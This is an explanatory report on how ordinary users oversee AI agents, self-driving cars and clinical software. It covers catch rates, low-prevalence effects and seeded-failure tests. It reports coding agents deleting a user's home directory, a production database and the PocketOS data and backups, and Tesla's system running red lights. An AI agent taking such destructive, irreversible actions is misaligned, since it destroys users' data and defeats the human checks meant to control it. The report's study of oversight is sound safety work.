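# Selecting and preparing ordinary users to oversee AI agents

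## What users take on when they are the safety check

Many AI products do part of a job on their own and rely on the user to catch their mistakes. A car steers and brakes while its owner watches the road. A coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands on a computer, asks its user to approve a command before running it. Clinical decision support software makes a recommendation that the clinician can accept, change or reject. In each case the user is the oversight layer, the person or mechanism that everyone else relies on to notice the system's failures and stop them before they do harm. Whether this works depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful failures that the overseer notices and stops in time.

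A driver using Tesla's driver-assistance package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), might have to intervene when the car stops properly at a red light, then pulls out before the light changes. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using the system. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the investigation, lists six crashes in which a Tesla went through a red light with the system on. Four of the crashes injured someone. At least some of the cars appear to have come to a complete stop first.

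A developer overseeing a coding agent may have to spot a dangerous action from a line of text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on permission prompts, in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve or refuse an action before it runs. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Most testers approved it, though their approval ran nothing harmful.

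The example of the doctor comes from a simulated intensive care ward where the patient was a mannequin. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to set drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One unsafe AI recommendation was to sharply increase the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

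### The four steps of the job

The user has to notice that something looks wrong, judge whether it is a failure, act before the harm happens, and report it so that someone can fix the system. Which step is hardest and how much time the user has for it depend on the product.

The hardest step for the driver is acting in time. Judging that a car shouldn't run a red light is quick and easy, but a car at 45 miles an hour covers about 20 metres a second. If the driver realises 40 metres from the stop line that the car isn't slowing, hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 30 metres, which leaves about half a second to react. The driver may well not realise any sooner, because a car that will brake late looks, at first, the same as one that won't brake at all. Some owners complained to NHTSA that the system gave no warning of what it was about to do, and the agency is examining whether some manoeuvres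 "forestall the driver's supervision". Failing to act in time can be fatal. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on.

A developer at a permission prompt can take as long as they like, because the agent waits, but judging the command is hard. Willison (2025) reproduces one that deleted most of the files on a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items look like ordinary project folders, but the last two characters stand for the user's entire home directory. Someone reading quickly would take the command for a routine cleanup. Sometimes even a careful reader can't see the danger from the text. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a software vendor's blog series, reports that the developer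 Mike Wolak lost every file he owned on one system in October 2025 with permission checks switched on. Claude Code's permission system had failed to detect how much the command would affect before he approved it.

Expertise helps less than one might expect, because what a command does depends on its context. Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform, a tool for building and tearing down cloud infrastructure. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* he describes accepting his agent's suggestion to run `terraform destroy`. He knew what the command does, but he had not noticed that the agent had just unpacked the file describing his live system into the working folder, so the command now applied to his production database. He had also been running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, and he later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed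 this coder's entire database*). Once a destructive command is running, there is almost no time to stop it. According to the OECD incident monitor entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent took nine seconds to wipe out the data of PocketOS, a rental management platform, which then had a 30-hour outage.

Festor and colleagues gave doctors about seven minutes per patient and put no time pressure on them. For doctors, too, the hard part is judging the recommendation, but often because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. Nobody knows the best dose of fluids and vasopressors for a given patient with sepsis, so checking a recommended dose means going back to the patient. The 19 doctors, out of 38, with usable eye-tracking data looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look more at the chart or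 the bedside monitor. They seem to have reacted to the number on the screen without investigating it. Most of the 38 still rejected the unsafe doses, which is encouraging, although the researchers had made those doses extreme and had each doctor choose a dose before seeing the software's. A subtler error, seen before the doctor has formed a view, would be harder to catch.

Reporting has no deadline, which makes it easy to skip. By December 2025 NHTSA's investigators had documented 80 violations, 62 of them from driver complaints, 14 from Tesla and four from the press, according to the trade site Electrek. Most of what the regulator knew therefore came from drivers who took the trouble to write in, and a driver who brakes in time has little reason to. Similarly, a doctor who rejects a dose can prescribe another without reporting the first. Reports sometimes lead to repairs. Several of the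 incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. The wider inquiry has gone slowly, and NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to provide an answer originally due on 19 January.

### Why companies give the job to customers

Manufacturers' reasons for relying on customers to supervise are partly a matter of inference, but cost is surely one of them, since customers do it unpaid. NHTSA's investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles, and no manufacturer could put a paid observer in each. Tesla did put a human observer in the front seat of each robotaxi when the service began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, but there were only about a dozen cars (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025).

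Customers also use the product in situations its makers would never think to test. A company testing a dozen cars in one city will not discover a troublesome intersection in Maryland. Grigorev's accident began with a new laptop and a file he had left on the old one, a combination that testers would be unlikely to plan for. This variety is a large part of the case for early access, in which a company gives an unfinished product to a limited group of customers before general release.

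Anthropic compared sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in which an automated classifier did the checking, using flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to such use. It concluded that the classifier did at least as well. In August 2026 it began making the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Sessions return to manual approval if the classifier keeps blocking the agent. A company can therefore use what it learns from customers' sessions to reduce the checking users have to do, at least where software can take it over.

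With cars, a further reason is how the product is classified, both legally and technically. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. Level 2, or partial automation, is driver assistance that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must watch the road and intervene when needed. NHTSA says the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic law. The level reflects the role the manufacturer gives the human, so even a very capable system can stay at Level 2 as long as its maker requires someone to supervise it. Coding agents have settings instead of levels. A Claude Code user can choose which actions need permission, and Nolan notes that some developers let the agent do more on its own to save time. In medicine, a human usually makes the final decision, though Festor and colleagues point out that even software that only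 advises faces demanding safety requirements.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main worry about this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process industries, where computers had taken over much of the routine control of the plant. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest. The rest is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

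Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner when taking over. By then something has already gone wrong, and the task calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades as well. Operators also need to understand what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to gain that understanding. Someone who has to step in at once must make decisions with very little information.

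Operators also struggle with monitoring. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. The obvious remedies have flaws. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often, to keep operators alert, would teach them to distrust it. Even if operators stay alert, they have to check the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes those decisions better than they do.

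Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She did not think a human takeover would be adequate for failures that unfold within a few seconds. She argued that these need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

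By that standard, a driver is a poor safeguard against a car that pulls out on red. The argument applies less well to the other two products. Developers face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, not a quiet display. The prompts wear them down, causing what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Even so, something like the vigilance decrement appeared in Anthropic's experiment, where testers caught fewer dangerous commands after a long run of prompts. The doctors in the sepsis study still examined the patient and chose a dose themselves, so loss of skill is less of a concern there as long as doctors keep working that way.

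Much of the difficulty is that dangerous actions are rare among those the user sees. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and most of those commands are probably harmless. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that a developer sees a hundred a day. The developer would then see a dangerous one about once every ten working days, and would be right to approve the other 999. Experiments rarely reproduce such a low rate. Festor and colleagues made two in six recommendations unsafe, which gave doctors good reason to stay suspicious.

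Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself, can affect even users who are neither tired nor bored. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research, with later evidence from clinical decision support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A doctor who prescribes a wrong dose because the software recommended it makes an error of commission, while a driver who lets the car roll into an intersection because no warning sounded makes an error of omission. Rest breaks may help with fading attention, but they probably do little for a user who accepts the output without checking it.

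### How professionals do the same job

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads employ safety operators, also called fallback test drivers, to sit in the cars and take over when something goes wrong. Their task is physically close to that of a Tesla owner using Full Self-Driving, but almost all the conditions they work under are different.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme, has published a best practice for choosing and preparing test drivers. AVSC (2019) recommends at least three years' driving experience, no serious moving violations in the past three years, a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal background check. It also advises companies to assess candidates' frame of mind through interviews and questionnaires, and to look for people who are interested in new technology but "not naively confident" in it, and who expect it to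 fail.

Training starts in a classroom and moves to a closed course, where candidates first practise ordinary driving and evasive manoeuvres. They learn what each sensor can and cannot detect. Instructors then create situations that the system cannot handle, or degrade the system on purpose, so that candidates get used to stepping in. Only those who pass a written test and a driving assessment go on to public roads, at first under supervision. AVSC rules out deliberate faults on public roads.

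Managers brief the crew at least daily on software changes and known limitations. Operators may not use their phones, and a monitoring system should record whether they are watching the road. The suggested baseline for breaks is 15 minutes after every two hours with the system driving. AVSC recommends a second person in the car during early testing, which gives some idea of how much labor this kind of oversight takes. After each trip or shift, the crew reviews what happened and documents every unplanned intervention, so reporting is a required part of the job.

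None of this proves that professionals catch most failures. The practice is voluntary, records what the member companies could agree on, and contains no catch rate. AVSC concedes that there is no definitive research on how long a shift should be, and two hours between breaks is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's half hour. AVSC does recognise her problem that operators have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, and says that monitoring the operators may then matter more. The practice does show how much preparation the industry thinks the task needs when it employs the operators.

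The practice expressly excludes Level 2, and therefore the customer. Later guidance has continued to focus on professionals. SAE International's *J3018* (2020) incorporated the consortium's recommendations on test drivers. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) set up a procedure for individual drivers to certify their skills, and AVSC (2026) covers the training of remote assistants, who help driverless cars from a distance.

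Of the three groups of users, clinicians come closest to the professionals. They are the most heavily selected and trained, with a medical degree, a licence to practise and usually senior colleagues to ask. But they are selected for skill at medicine, which does not guarantee skill at catching software errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 registered physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Those who received AI advice with planted errors did worse than those who received sound advice. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

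Developers fall in between. Many have years of experience, but nobody needs a licence to run a coding agent, and engineers told Nolan that companies now give junior or less technical people work that senior staff used to do. Drivers are the least selected and least trained. For a time, Tesla admitted applicants based on a score of their recorded driving, but the only qualification all drivers share is an ordinary licence, which certifies that a person can drive a car but doesn't test whether they can supervise one.

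## Setting a target catch rate and testing users against it

A company that relies on its users as the oversight layer has to choose a target catch rate itself, since neither a driving licence nor the AVSC practice supplies one. It can start from a short formula:

*missed failures = actions × base rate × (1 − catch rate)*

The base rate is how often harmful failures occur among the actions users see. Suppose a coding agent has 10,000 users, each user sees 100 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 is harmful. Together the users see a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. If they catch 90% of the harmful actions, one gets through each day. If they catch 14%, about the share that Anthropic's testers caught, 8.6 get through. Each user sees a harmful action only about once every 1,000 days, too rarely to learn from.

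The company can set a target by working backwards from the number of misses it will accept. If agents attempt 70 harmful actions a week and the company will accept one miss, its users have to catch 98.6% of them. The acceptable number depends on how much harm a miss does, so each kind of failure needs its own target. An overall catch rate of 90% could mean that users stop every attempt to delete a test file and miss every attempt to delete a database.

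The base rate and the catch rate can also rise or fall together. Suppose engineers make the agent ten times more reliable, so that it attempts one harmful action a day instead of ten. If users relax and their catch rate falls from 50% to 10%, misses fall from 5 a day to 0.9, a less than sixfold improvement. If their catch rate falls from 95% to 40%, misses rise from 0.5 a day to 0.6. A catch rate measured on last year's agent may therefore be wrong for this year's, so a company should test users again after a large upgrade.

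### Hits, misses and false alarms

A user could catch every harmful action by refusing everything, so a target catch rate means little without a limit on false alarms. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) applies signal detection theory, which accounts for both, to airport screeners. Stopping a harmful action is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping an acceptable action is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection. The catch rate is the hit rate with a time limit, since a user who spots a harmful action too late has not stopped it.

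The theory separates a person's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell harmful from harmless, from their criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they stop something. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. Take a developer who stops 90% of harmful commands and 10% of harmless ones. Their d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6. A second developer stops only half of the harmful commands and one in 200 of the harmless ones. Their d′ is 0 + 2.58, again about 2.6. The two are equally good at telling commands apart, but the second needs more convincing. At 100 commands a day, the first developer refuses about ten good commands daily and the second about one every two days. It is easy to guess which habit a busy person would drift into.

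The measure d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much for harmful items as for harmless ones. Buser notes that X-ray screening does not seem to meet this assumption, and prefers a related measure, d*a*, that allows the amount of variation to differ. A company that does not want to choose between the measures can report the hit rate and the false alarm rate together.

When harmful actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can lead to many needless interventions for each harmful action caught. If the 10,000 users wrongly stopped 1% of acceptable actions, they would make about 10,000 needless interventions a day to catch at most ten harmful actions.

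Companies already record approval rates, complaints and crash totals, but none of these is enough by itself to calculate a catch rate. At Claude Code's approval rate of 97%, the users in the example would refuse 30,000 actions a day, which could include all ten harmful actions or none of them. People don't complain about failures they didn't notice. Crash totals leave out the failures users caught and the misses that, by luck, didn't end in a crash. Even a complete count of misses would not be enough without the total number of failures. Five misses could mean that users caught half of ten failures or 90% of fifty.

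To calculate a catch rate, a company has to know how many failures there were. The surest way to know is to insert seeded failures, which are harmless imitations of real ones, without warning the overseer. The company also has to keep them rare, because rarity itself affects how many of them people catch.

### The effect of rarity on detection

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for targets in pictures somewhat like the ones baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, it has since appeared in searches of mammograms and skin lesions, and in spotting hazards on the road.

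*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) was an early reply. It suggested that people often see the rare target but are so used to answering "absent" that they press that key too soon. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food, and ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When tools appeared in 50%, 10% and 2% of displays, the group without the key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of them. The group with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the rise was no longer statistically significant. Before corrections, this second group had missed 27% of the tools at the 2% rate, so most of those misses were slips that they noticed and corrected.

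The experiment had only ten people in each group, but it is relevant to product design. Developers approve permission prompts quickly and nearly always give the same answer, and Fleck and Mitroff would expect slips under those conditions. Unlike drivers, developers might be able to correct some of these slips if there were a short delay before an irreversible command runs and a button to withdraw the approval.

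Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would matter much in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in a working breast-screening service in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory and each of the other eight by at least one, so the cancers were visible and the readers had the skill to see them.

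The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that share. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. A better-controlled comparison would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer.

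*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people are more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, while their sensitivity does not reliably change. They shift from the first developer's habits towards the second's. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. Such feedback is scarce outside the laboratory, so experiments may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias. However, the radiologists at the breast-screening service did their ordinary work without a verdict after each case, and they still missed many more cancers when cancers were rare. Developers also get some feedback, because nothing goes wrong after almost all of their approvals.

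Inattention may be a large part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If this is right, keeping users focused will help more than telling them to be more suspicious.

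Nearly all of this research concerns failures far more common than those of a good AI product. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled showed targets 2 to 5% of the time, and few went below 1%. The best evidence on rarer targets comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of trials of the game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. One of the researchers, Mitroff, had earlier argued that rare targets are rarely missed. The players had nothing at stake, and searching luggage is a different task from reviewing permission prompts. Still, one harmful action in 100,000 is 150 times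 rarer than the 0.15% cut-off, and nothing in these results suggests that detection recovers as targets get even rarer.

### Running a seeded-failure test

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method as a routine audit. With some changes it would serve for AI products too.

The company should first choose failures that resemble the ones it expects, in kind and in difficulty. If the test includes only blatant errors, users will look better than they are. The study radiologist who picked the mammograms included different types of tumour at several levels of difficulty, and a biopsy had confirmed each cancer. For a coding agent, the failures might range from a command that plainly erases the disk to one that is dangerous only because of a file in the current folder. Half of the planted mammograms were known to be normal, so the researchers could use them to count false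 alarms. The company should likewise include unusual but harmless actions.

It then hides the seeds in real work. The planted mammograms carried invented names and identity numbers, along with suitable histories, and no radiologist reported recognising one. The seeds should appear at random times, including late in long sessions, because a test that always places them in the first ten minutes will miss the vigilance decrement.

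The next step is to make sure that a missed seed does no harm. At the hospital, the researchers blocked the planted cases from any official interpretation. The maker of a coding agent can change only the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did. It should also consider users who catch the seed, since someone who thinks an agent is wiping their files may stop a job that was running properly. With clinical software, a planted recommendation must never become a real order, and checking it takes time away from real patients. Cars are the hardest case because nobody should make a customer's car run a red light to see whether the customer brakes. That leaves simulators and closed courses, where drivers know they are being tested and probably pay closer attention.

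For every seed, the company records what the user did and how long they took. It should set the deadline in advance, based on when a real failure would have done damage. If a command would have finished in nine seconds, stopping it after twelve counts as a miss, as does not responding at all. It helps to ask users afterwards why they stepped in, because someone who refused a dangerous command only because they wanted a different file name has not caught the problem.

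Finally, the company tells the user. The breast-screening service told radiologists that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it, so those who missed a planted cancer were not told at the time. That suits a study designed to leave behaviour undisturbed. If the aim is also to improve detection, it may be better to tell users straight away, particularly about their misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) recommends this because people who never learn that they overlooked a target go on believing that targets are rarer than they are. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, but did not know when the planted cases would come.

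### How many seeded failures a test needs

Suppose that a company wants to be 95% confident that a particular user catches more than 90% of failures. If the user makes no mistakes, this takes 29 seeded failures. Someone whose true catch rate is exactly 90% has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, of catching 29 in a row by luck. For 28 in a row the probability is 5.2%, which is slightly too high. A user who misses one needs 46 attempts in total, with 45 catches, to give the same assurance. The number climbs steeply with the target:

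| Catch rate to exceed | Catches in a row needed | Time at one seed a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | about 3 months |
| 90% | 29 | nearly 7 months |
| 95% | 59 | just over a year |
| 99% | 299 | nearly 6 years |

Waiting for real failures instead would be hopeless. At one every 1,000 days, a user would take 79 years to meet 29 of them.

The calculation treats the seeds as independent and equally hard to catch, so catching 29 copies of one obvious error would prove much less. Even someone who catches 95% of failures has less than a one in four chance of catching 29 in a row, so a company that requires a perfect run will turn away most of the people it is looking for. If it accepts a shorter run, it will let in some users who fall below the target.

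Estimating the average catch rate for a whole group takes far fewer seeds per user than estimating each user's rate. If 400 randomly chosen users each get one seed and 90% of them catch it, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The average is enough for the missed-failures formula, but it doesn't identify the users who miss most. Evans and colleagues treated a whole radiology practice as a single observer because its 14 radiologists saw only about eight planted cases each, too few to judge each one separately.

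Ranking individuals takes even more data. Buser analysed records from a European airport and found that reaching a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for scores used to distinguish between people, takes around 100 planted threats per screener. An earlier analysis of up to seven months of data for cabin-baggage screeners had found reliabilities below 0.58. An employer can collect 100 results from someone who looks at bags all day, but a customer would have to respond to a great many fake emergencies to provide as many.

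### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have used seeded failures for years, in a practice called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. According to Buser, about 1 to 4% of images contain one of these fake threats. When screeners spot the threat, the system tells them it was a test. The system also records every response. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate from screening until they retrain and pass a test.

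Making convincing fakes has proved difficult. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the threat sat at an impossible angle, ran through another object, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the projected threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. An AI company could easily make the same mistake, for instance by planting a command in a style that its agent never uses.

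One way to check such a score is to compare it with a different kind of test. Many airports send people through the checkpoint with real threat items hidden on them or in their bags, and Buser used the results of these covert tests to judge the projected images. He found that, with enough images per screener, the hit rate can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect real threats. That supports using the hit rate to compare screeners, but not necessarily treating 88% as the rate at which they catch real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different settings, so the gap doesn't measure the error in either, but it is wide enough to justify a second test.

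Planted threats also change the behaviour they measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, 80% of the extra targets were the same letter. The students' hit rate on the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In another experiment, some students never saw one of the letters in the extra trials, and their detection of it did not improve. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the extra trials drew students' eyes towards shapes like the common target, without making them search more of the display.

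Seeding may make users better at the job. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not. But users who get many seeded file deletions may become better at spotting deletions without becoming better at noticing an agent that sends passwords to a stranger. Their score on the seeds would then be higher than their catch rate for failures in general. Using varied seeds and changing them over time should reduce this problem, though Becker and colleagues doubt that frequent tests could cover every kind of threat that baggage screeners face.

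Seeding test cases may not be the best way to raise the catch rate either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A second person is expensive for a hospital and usually not an option for a customer, but for some products an automated checker could do the second check.

How often the company should seed depends on what it wants to learn. If a developer sees 500 actions a week, one seed a week is 200 times the real rate of harmful actions in the example. Nearly every dangerous-looking prompt would be fake, and some users might start to treat the real ones as drills. If the company plans to keep seeding at that rate for as long as it sells the product, it is at least measuring the catch rate under the conditions users will keep working in. If it plans to stop, it needs an estimate from users who aren't expecting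 a test. It could give a random sample of users one seed each after months of ordinary use, then compare their catch rate with that of the users it tests every week.

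## What to expect from drivers supervising driver assistance

The best evidence on how often drivers catch failures comes from test tracks, where researchers can let a car fail without endangering anyone. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 people supervised a car that drove itself almost flawlessly for half an hour. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing an obstacle that the automation did not respond to. In two of the three experiments, 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it.

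### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

The drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) sat in a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled car along a rural test road at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat acted as the automation. The obstacle was a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could glimpse it from about 200 metres away as they came over a crest, but the lead car then hid it until about three seconds before impact. Allowing for braking distance, they had about a second and a half to react, three times as long as the driver in the earlier red-light example.

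The Volvo Cars researchers had prepared these drivers better than most car buyers are prepared. Sixteen of the 76 read written instructions, and the other 60 had classroom training on what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. All of them knew they could steer or brake at any time. If they looked away for too long or too often, the car reminded them to watch the road, and the reminders kept their eyes on it. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the rest. Crash rates were similar for the inflatable car and the garbage bag, even though a driver might sensibly decide to run over a bag.

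Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the obstacle, assumes the car has detected it too, and waits for the car to respond. By the time the driver realizes it won't, there is no room left to stop. After the drive, 95% of those who had crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Some never put their hands on the wheel. This differs from the vigilance decrement because these drivers were looking in the right place when they needed to act, so a camera tracking their eyes would not have detected a problem.

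In the follow-up by Pipkorn and colleagues, each driver rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, and high-trust drivers generally reacted later than low-trust drivers or not at all. However, drivers gave these ratings after the event, when those who had hit the inflatable car had an obvious reason to say that they had trusted the system. Their behavior beforehand is better evidence. During the preceding half hour, 70% of those who later crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead, and researchers have since tried to predict crashes from such patterns.

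At best, these drivers had a catch rate of 72%, and with only 76 of them the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 81%. A company that had set a target of 90% would have to conclude that its users had failed. The test was hard in one respect, since many failures on the road give more than three seconds' warning, but it was easy in others. Someone sat in the back seat, there was no other traffic, and the drivers had been trusting the system for only half an hour, whereas an owner may have used it for a year.

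### How supervision changes over weeks

From autumn 2012, Google employees who volunteered from outside its self-driving car project used automated Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute, according to the project's monthly report for October 2015. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They promised in writing to do so and knew that a camera was filming them. They liked the cars, but within weeks some had stopped paying proper attention. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone from. Google abandoned the idea of a driver who stands by to take over and set out to build cars that need no driver.

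The account gives no figures for how many people took part or how often they lapsed, and by 2015 Google had a commercial reason to argue against driver assistance. Still, the participants were volunteers who had received instructions, given written promises and agreed to be filmed by their employer, so most customers would have less reason than they did to follow instructions.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab have since measured this kind of drift by filming volunteers who drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Ten of them drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), now corrected for errors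 in how the team coded the video, reports that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, after a month as at the beginning. They were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These multiples are rough because they come from only ten drivers, and the 17-fold rise may have started from a very low rate.

In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to groups of ten, ten and nine people, comparing their first two weeks with their second two. In the second two weeks, participants had higher odds of being distracted or driving hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the groups had got worse over the month. The third had been distracted and hands-free from the start, which the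 researchers did not expect. They suggest that this group may have done much of its driving on roads where the system works well. A company therefore can't assume that new users will start out careful, or that those who do will stay careful after the first two weeks.

Neither study counted the failures that drivers missed. Both show how far drivers strayed from what supervision requires, and the Volvo track tests suggest that even drivers who don't stray may fail to act.

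Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla owners who used Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways, and FSD Beta, an early-access system that also drove on city streets. Users described becoming complacent with Autopilot. Some let their minds wander, some hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the check that their hands were on it, and some had fallen asleep. But FSD Beta made them tense, because they had to be ready for it to do something dangerous at any moment.

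These are self-reports, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about their car are probably more enthusiastic about it than most. But the contrast is what Bainbridge would have predicted, because people stay more alert when they supervise an unreliable system. FSD has improved a good deal since those interviews, so its users today may behave more like the Autopilot users than the nervous beta testers.

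### What drivers on public roads had time to catch

Two NHTSA investigations bear on whether drivers using FSD could have stopped its failures. The one into traffic violations, PE25012, began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Apart from running red lights, the most common violation was entering lanes of oncoming traffic, described in 22 reports. In some of these cases, the driver had little notice or opportunity to intervene.

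Many of the reports seem to describe drivers intervening successfully. One owner told NHTSA that their car approached a red light at about 70 mph without slowing down. The driver took over and stopped it at the intersection while traffic crossed at speed in both directions. Only three of the 44 incidents that NHTSA took from owners' complaints were crashes, compared with 11 of the 14 that came from manufacturers' crash reports and the press.

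No crash occurred in 44 of the 58 incidents (76%). This share can't be treated as the rate at which drivers catch failures, because complaints leave out too many failures, both caught and missed, and some of the 44 may have avoided a crash only by luck.

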